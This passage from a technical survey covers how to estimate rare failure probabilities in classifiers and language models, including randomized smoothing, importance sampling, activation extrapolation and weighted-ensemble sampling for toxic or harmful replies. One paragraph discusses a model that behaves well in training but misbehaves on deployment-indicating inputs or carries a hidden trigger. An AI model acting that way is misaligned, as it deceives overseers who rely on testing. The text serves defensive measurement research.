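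They tested these settings on a residual network for ImageNet. Full certification with 2,000 noisy copies certified 70.06% of the images. The proxy alone approved 56.11% of the images, including some that the full certificate had rejected, which made up 2.29% of all images. This took 51 forward passes per image, one for the proxy and 50 for the majority vote over noisy copies that gives the prediction. Another version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. It used an average of 829 passes and approved 72.35% of the images, 2.29 points more than full certification because of the proxy's extra approvals. The guarantee for this version is also marginal.

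The reduction from 2,000 passes to 51 is less impressive when compared with a procedure that stops early. A radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5 requires only that p_A exceed 0.61. If the true value is 0.95, Wald's test needs about 22 copies on average to decide whether it does, at an error level of 0.001 and with a per-input guarantee. The proxy's advantage is on harder images, where a sequential test can need thousands of copies but the proxy still gives an answer in a single pass.

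### When the offline sampling pays for itself

A surrogate moves the sampling from deployment to preparation. If each training image needs as many copies as direct sampling would use on a new image, the surrogate reduces total sampling only after it has certified about as many images as the training set contains. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' work, sampling took 180 to 190 hours and training the surrogate took at most 70 minutes.

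Park and colleagues find that RRISE breaks even with direct sampling at 10,000 copies per image after about 50,000 images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 on FashionMNIST and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, which are the sizes of the training sets. It takes more images to break even with methods that adapt the number of copies to the image. On CIFAR-10, two such methods used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average, and the paper puts the break-even points at about 211,000 and 181,000 images. Its own formula, the number of offline passes divided by the passes saved per image, gives about 85,000 and 69,000.

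Stopping early at a fixed radius delays the break-even point further. At 2,000 copies per image, roughly what Voráček's betting method used in several of its tests, RRISE would need 250,000 CIFAR-10 images to break even. The developer also has to repeat the offline sampling after retraining the base classifier or changing the noise level σ.

A proxy certificate takes much less preparation because it needs no surrogate. Computing the full certificate for 1,000 calibration images takes 2 million passes. The proxy then saves 1,949 passes per new image, which offsets the preparation after about 1,000 images.

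## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It can output the token with the largest logit, so that the same prompt always gives the same result, or draw each token at random with the softmax probabilities until the reply is complete. The randomness can therefore come from the prompt or from the reply. If the prompt is random and the model always outputs the token with the largest logit, p is the probability that a prompt causes a failure. If the prompt is fixed and the reply is random, p is the probability that a reply to that prompt fails.

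Suppose the failure probability p is one in 100,000, whether the randomness comes from the prompts or from the replies. If it comes from the prompts, one prompt in 100,000 fails every time, and anyone who finds it can reproduce the failure. If it comes from the replies, repeating any one prompt about 69,000 times gives an even chance of at least one failure. A tester who draws one reply to each of many prompts estimates only the average failure rate over prompts and replies, and needs several replies per prompt to tell the two cases apart.

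Direct sampling and the Clopper-Pearson bound work as before, because they depend only on the number of failures. The faster methods are harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. Text has no small perturbations. A prompt of 33 tokens has about 1.6 million neighbours that differ in one token, and any of them may mean something quite different. A reply can run to hundreds of tokens, each requiring another forward pass. There may also be no score s(x) that shows how close the model came to failing. For a single output token, the gap between its logit and the largest other logit can serve as the score, but no logit measures how close a polite refusal came to being a harmful answer.

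### Random prompts and rare tokens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the first case in its simplest form. Wu and Hilton draw each token of the prompt independently from a known distribution and estimate how often a given target token gets the largest logit. The models are transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight prompt distributions include random hexadecimal strings, English words in random order, and fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only at the end, to avoid tuning the methods to the test.

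"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" measured the true token probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. For each model and distribution, it used up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,536 model calls per target. With that many direct samples, a token with probability one in a million appears at least once in only 6% of experiments.

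Two of their four methods are forms of importance sampling. The first keeps the positions in the prompt independent but changes how often each token appears. For every position i and token x, it averages the gradient of the target logit over a batch of prompts, which gives a linear estimate s_i(x) of how much that token raises the target logit. It then draws tokens with probability proportional to

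p_i(x) · exp(s_i(x)/T),

where p_i is the original distribution and T a tuned temperature. At T = 1, a token whose score is higher by 2 becomes 7.4 times as common relative to the other. The method updates the scores after each of 256 batches. Every batch uses a proposal that depends only on earlier batches, and its weights are known exactly, so the estimate is unbiased.

Linear scores miss interactions, for example when a target token becomes likely only if the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. The second method therefore gives each whole prompt a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(M_t/T), where M_t is the target logit. The method can't sample from this distribution directly, so it runs 32 random walks using Metropolis-Hastings. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects it. The walks take 1,024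 steps to settle and another 2,048 to produce samples. Because the walks are finite and the method estimates a normalizing constant from them, its estimate is not exactly unbiased.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods don't need any samples in which the model outputs the target token. They run the model on ordinary random prompts, fit a distribution to its activations, and calculate the probability under that distribution that the target token would be the model's top output.

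The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the largest logit, then calculates the probability from the distribution's tail, with a few adjustable constants. The other method, quadratic logit decomposition, works on the activation vector, the 512 numbers from which the last layer computes all the logits. It has four steps.

1. Record the activation vectors of n random prompts, and rescale them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
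2. Find the shortest rescaled vector that makes the model output the target token. If the activations were normal, this would be the most probable failure point that FORM looks for.
3. Split each recorded vector into its component along that direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every component with every remainder, and report the share of the n² combinations that produce the target token.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. Sorting the components makes it possible to count the successes without checking each vector, so nearly all the computation is in the original forward passes.

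The method saves more samples when the two parts influence the output more equally. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard normal numbers, a and b. If the token appears when a + b exceeds a threshold, the method needs about p^(−1/2) samples, or 32,000 at p = 10⁻⁹. If the condition is on a + 2b, it needs p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If the condition is on a alone, recombining doesn't help, and the method needs a billion samples, as many as direct sampling.

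The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but they may only be uncorrelated. If large values of one tend to occur with large values of the other, the artificial vectors follow the wrong distribution.

### Which method came closest

Wu and Hilton score an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the Itakura-Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 0 when the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so an error by a factor of ten counts the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. It is larger for underestimates. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. An estimate of 0 would make the loss infinite. To avoid this, they pass each method's outputs through a fitted curve, ap̂^c + b, whose constants they choose using the true probabilities of the other target tokens.

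The table gives the loss averaged over the eight distributions. The first row gives the loss for the best single constant, which replaces direct sampling because direct sampling returns 0 for most of these tokens.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
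| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walks | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling came first, extrapolation second and direct sampling last. The random walks did best on the largest model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. None of the methods is precise. A single estimate has a loss of 1.48 if it is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. Results also varied greatly between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walks had a loss of 0.55 for one kind of prompt and 2.08 for hexadecimal strings.

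The comparison also favours importance sampling when there are many targets, because each importance sampler uses its 65,536 calls on one token, while extrapolation reuses the same calls for all 256, as direct sampling can. Over 256 tokens, the importance samplers make at least 16.8 million calls per distribution. The same number of direct samples would contain about 17 hits for a token of probability one in a million, which gives a relative error of 24%. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for a few targets, or for the rarest ones.

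### The case for extrapolation

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation even though it performed worse than importance sampling. An importance sampler has to find prompts that produce the rare output, and if it finds none, its estimate is 0. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can find an input with a given output. No search would succeed, but the probability of any particular output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

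Their second reason concerns training. A developer could reduce a rare behaviour by training the model to lower its estimated probability. With importance sampling, this means finding bad prompts and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. An extrapolated estimate doesn't depend on finding a bad prompt, so training against it would be a new tool. They have in mind a model that behaves well in training but misbehaves on inputs that indicate it has been deployed, and such inputs might be very hard to find.

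The hash example works because its outputs look random. If a trained model had a hidden trigger that left no trace in its activations on ordinary prompts, a distribution fitted to those activations would contain no information about the trigger. The independence assumption also already limits accuracy in the experiments. With many more samples than the standard number, quadratic logit decomposition improved for a while and then levelled off, still less accurate than importance sampling.

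None of the four methods provides a confidence bound. The importance samplers can miss a whole family of triggering prompts, and extrapolation has an error of unknown size that more samples do not remove.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same models, prompt distributions and reference probabilities. They run splitting on the activation vector, which, unlike discrete text, can change by small amounts. The score is the target's logit minus the largest other logit, so computing it requires only the last layer.

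They first record 65,536 activation vectors, rescale them, and model each coordinate as an independent Student-t variable, which has heavier tails than a normal one. Splitting then runs with 2,000 copies and 900 moves per level. The moves follow the gradient of the fitted density, whereas those in the method of Tit and colleagues follow the gradient of the score. The density gradient keeps the copies among plausible activations, while the rising levels push them towards those that produce the target token.

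The comparison uses a new loss. Parulekar and Liu object that the Itakura-Saito loss needs the fitted curve, which requires the true probabilities that a tester doesn't have in practice. Their replacement is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, integrated from p to p̂,

multiplied by p^(a−2) so that the loss depends mostly on the ratio of the estimate to the truth. With a = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high. With a = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura-Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite for an estimate of 0.

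The table shows how much the ranking on the four-layer model depends on this choice. The last two columns use each method's raw outputs, without a fitted curve.

| Method | Itakura-Saito, after fitting | New loss, a = 1.5 | New loss, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walks | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
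| Splitting in activation space | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling falls from first place to last because it often returns 0 for the rarest tokens. At a = 1.5, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten has a loss of about 3, while an estimate of 0 has a loss of about 30 for a token of probability 10⁻⁹ and 3,400 for one of probability 10⁻⁵. The large average losses therefore mostly reflect how often a method returns 0 and how small ε is. Parulekar and Liu confirm that the losses of the importance samplers fall steeply as ε grows. They also corrected a numerical error in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved the method's results.

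The ranking of the two activation methods depends on which errors matter more. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps it when underestimates are penalized heavily. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token. At a = 1.5, splitting did clearly better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. Part of this lead comes from tokens whose reference probability is uncertain, since a token of probability 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. Without the tokens that had fewer than 20 hits, splitting was no longer better on every model, though it kept its advantage on rare tokens with reliable references.

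Splitting estimates the probability of the target token under the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the true one in the tails that determine the estimate. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low when the fitted distribution had normal tails. With the default Student-t distribution, one was, and with still heavier tails, none were. The 65,536 recorded vectors contain almost no information about these tails, so the estimate depends on the tail shape assumed. Repeating the run does not reveal the problem, because repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by a factor of at most about 1.3, while the errors varied between tokens with a standard deviation of a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and distribution.

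Some of the activations the method visits may not correspond to any prompt. Parulekar and Liu describe the result as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as quadratic logit decomposition, and 3 to 7 times as long as importance sampling.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also applies splitting to language models, using levels of increasing severity. The method represents the random quantity as a vector of real numbers and is meant for models whose internals the tester cannot see.

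### Random replies to a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the tester needs a judge, usually another model, to rate each complete reply. A reply counts as a failure if its rating reaches a threshold. The model gives the exact probability of any reply, so the weights for importance sampling are easy to compute. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) finds rare replies by repeatedly editing a reply and accepting or rejecting each edit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a version of the model whose internal activations are shifted to make harmful replies more common, then reweights them. The paper's estimates from 1,000 replies mostly agree with direct estimates from 10,000.

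*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no proposal distribution. The method, which physicists developed for simulating molecules, draws every token from the original model and changes only how many continuations each partial reply gets. Suppose 100 partial replies each carry a weight of 0.01, and after a few tokens two of them look as if they might turn toxic. The method puts those two in one group and the other 98 in a second, then continues 50 replies from each group. The 50 copies of the first two share a weight of 0.02, so each carries 0.0004. The 50 drawn from the second group share a weight of 0.98, so each carries 0.0196. If five replies from the first group and none from the second end up toxic, the estimated probability of a toxic reply is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

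The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the replies. As with the random paths that Bréhier and colleagues studied, each duplicate continues from where it is, and every continuation is an exact draw from the model. The grouping affects only the variance, but a poor grouping can increase it compared with no grouping, because a reply that looks harmless and then turns toxic adds 0.0196 to the estimate at once.

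Liu and colleagues compared several groupings on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each run used 14,336 samples. Grouping by the judge's rating of the unfinished story had a gain of 0.38, meaning it needed more samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. The first few tokens contain little for the judge to rate. Grouping by the model's internal activations early on, and by the rating later, had a gain of up to 2.16, meaning direct sampling would need up to about twice as many samples.

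The gain is small, and a single run is still very imprecise. The best version had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. By the same variance calculation, the two importance samplers compared, which learn their proposals, did worse than direct sampling, with gains of about 0.47 and 0.63. The paper reports that the best versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference probability, but that reference was estimated from only 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it has a relative error of 28%.

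Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, where failures are much less rare. In the three Llama categories in their main results, the probability of failure ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, and each run used 1,024 samples. At a probability of 2.59%, the weighted ensemble's estimates scattered by 0.52 percentage points over five runs, compared with an expected 0.50 for direct sampling with the same number of samples. At 0.25%, the scatter was 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for direct sampling. The advantage on these models therefore appears only for the rarest category, and five runs are too few to measure it well.

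Weighted-ensemble sampling has a clearer benefit when the definition of failure changes after sampling. In another test on TinyStories, lowering the judge's threshold raised the failure probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the old weighted-ensemble samples, with activation-based grouping, were within about 2% of the new reference value. The importance samplers' estimates were about 60% too low, because a proposal aimed at the old failures rarely produces the new ones.

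Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal for large ensembles, but this does not give a usable interval here, because the estimate is never negative and its standard deviation is larger than its mean. A valid bound could treat each run as one observation between 0 and 1. With the empirical Bernstein inequality at α = 0.001, however, even 40 runs with identical estimates would only show that p is below about 0.45. Drawing the same number of samples directly, 573,440, would produce about seven toxic stories and a Clopper-Pearson bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, less than three times the true value.

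### Smoothing a vision-language model

In 2025, Seferis and colleagues extended randomized smoothing to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Smoothing takes a vote over classes, so they added a classifier, called an oracle, that assigns a class to each written answer. The oracle can label each answer harmful or harmless, map it to one of a robot's possible commands, or group answers with the same meaning. Smoothing then works as it does for any classifier, with a vote over the labels of the answers to noisy copies of the image.

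The certificate also holds if the model samples its answers at random. The probability that a given noisy image gets the label "harmless" can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of being exactly 0 or 1, and the proof of Salman and colleagues covers any function with values in this range. If the tester generates one answer for each noisy copy, the labels are independent yes-or-no outcomes, so the Clopper-Pearson bound on their average remains valid. The certificate therefore accounts for the randomness of both the image noise and the sampled answers.

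Certification would be impractical with the standard 100,000 copies of each image, since every copy requires a whole generated answer. An analysis of how the radius depends on the sample size allows a reduction to between 100 and 1,000 answers per image, and the method was used to defend a model against a recent attack on its safety training. The reported effect on the certified radius is small, which is plausible for moderate radii. However, at α = 0.001, the certified radius still cannot exceed 1.50σ with 100 answers or 2.46σ with 1,000.

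Unlike the faster estimators for rare tokens and toxic stories, this procedure gives a guarantee for each input. The guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the question. It applies to the oracle's labels, so if the oracle labels a harmful answer harmless, the answer also counts as harmless in the certificate.
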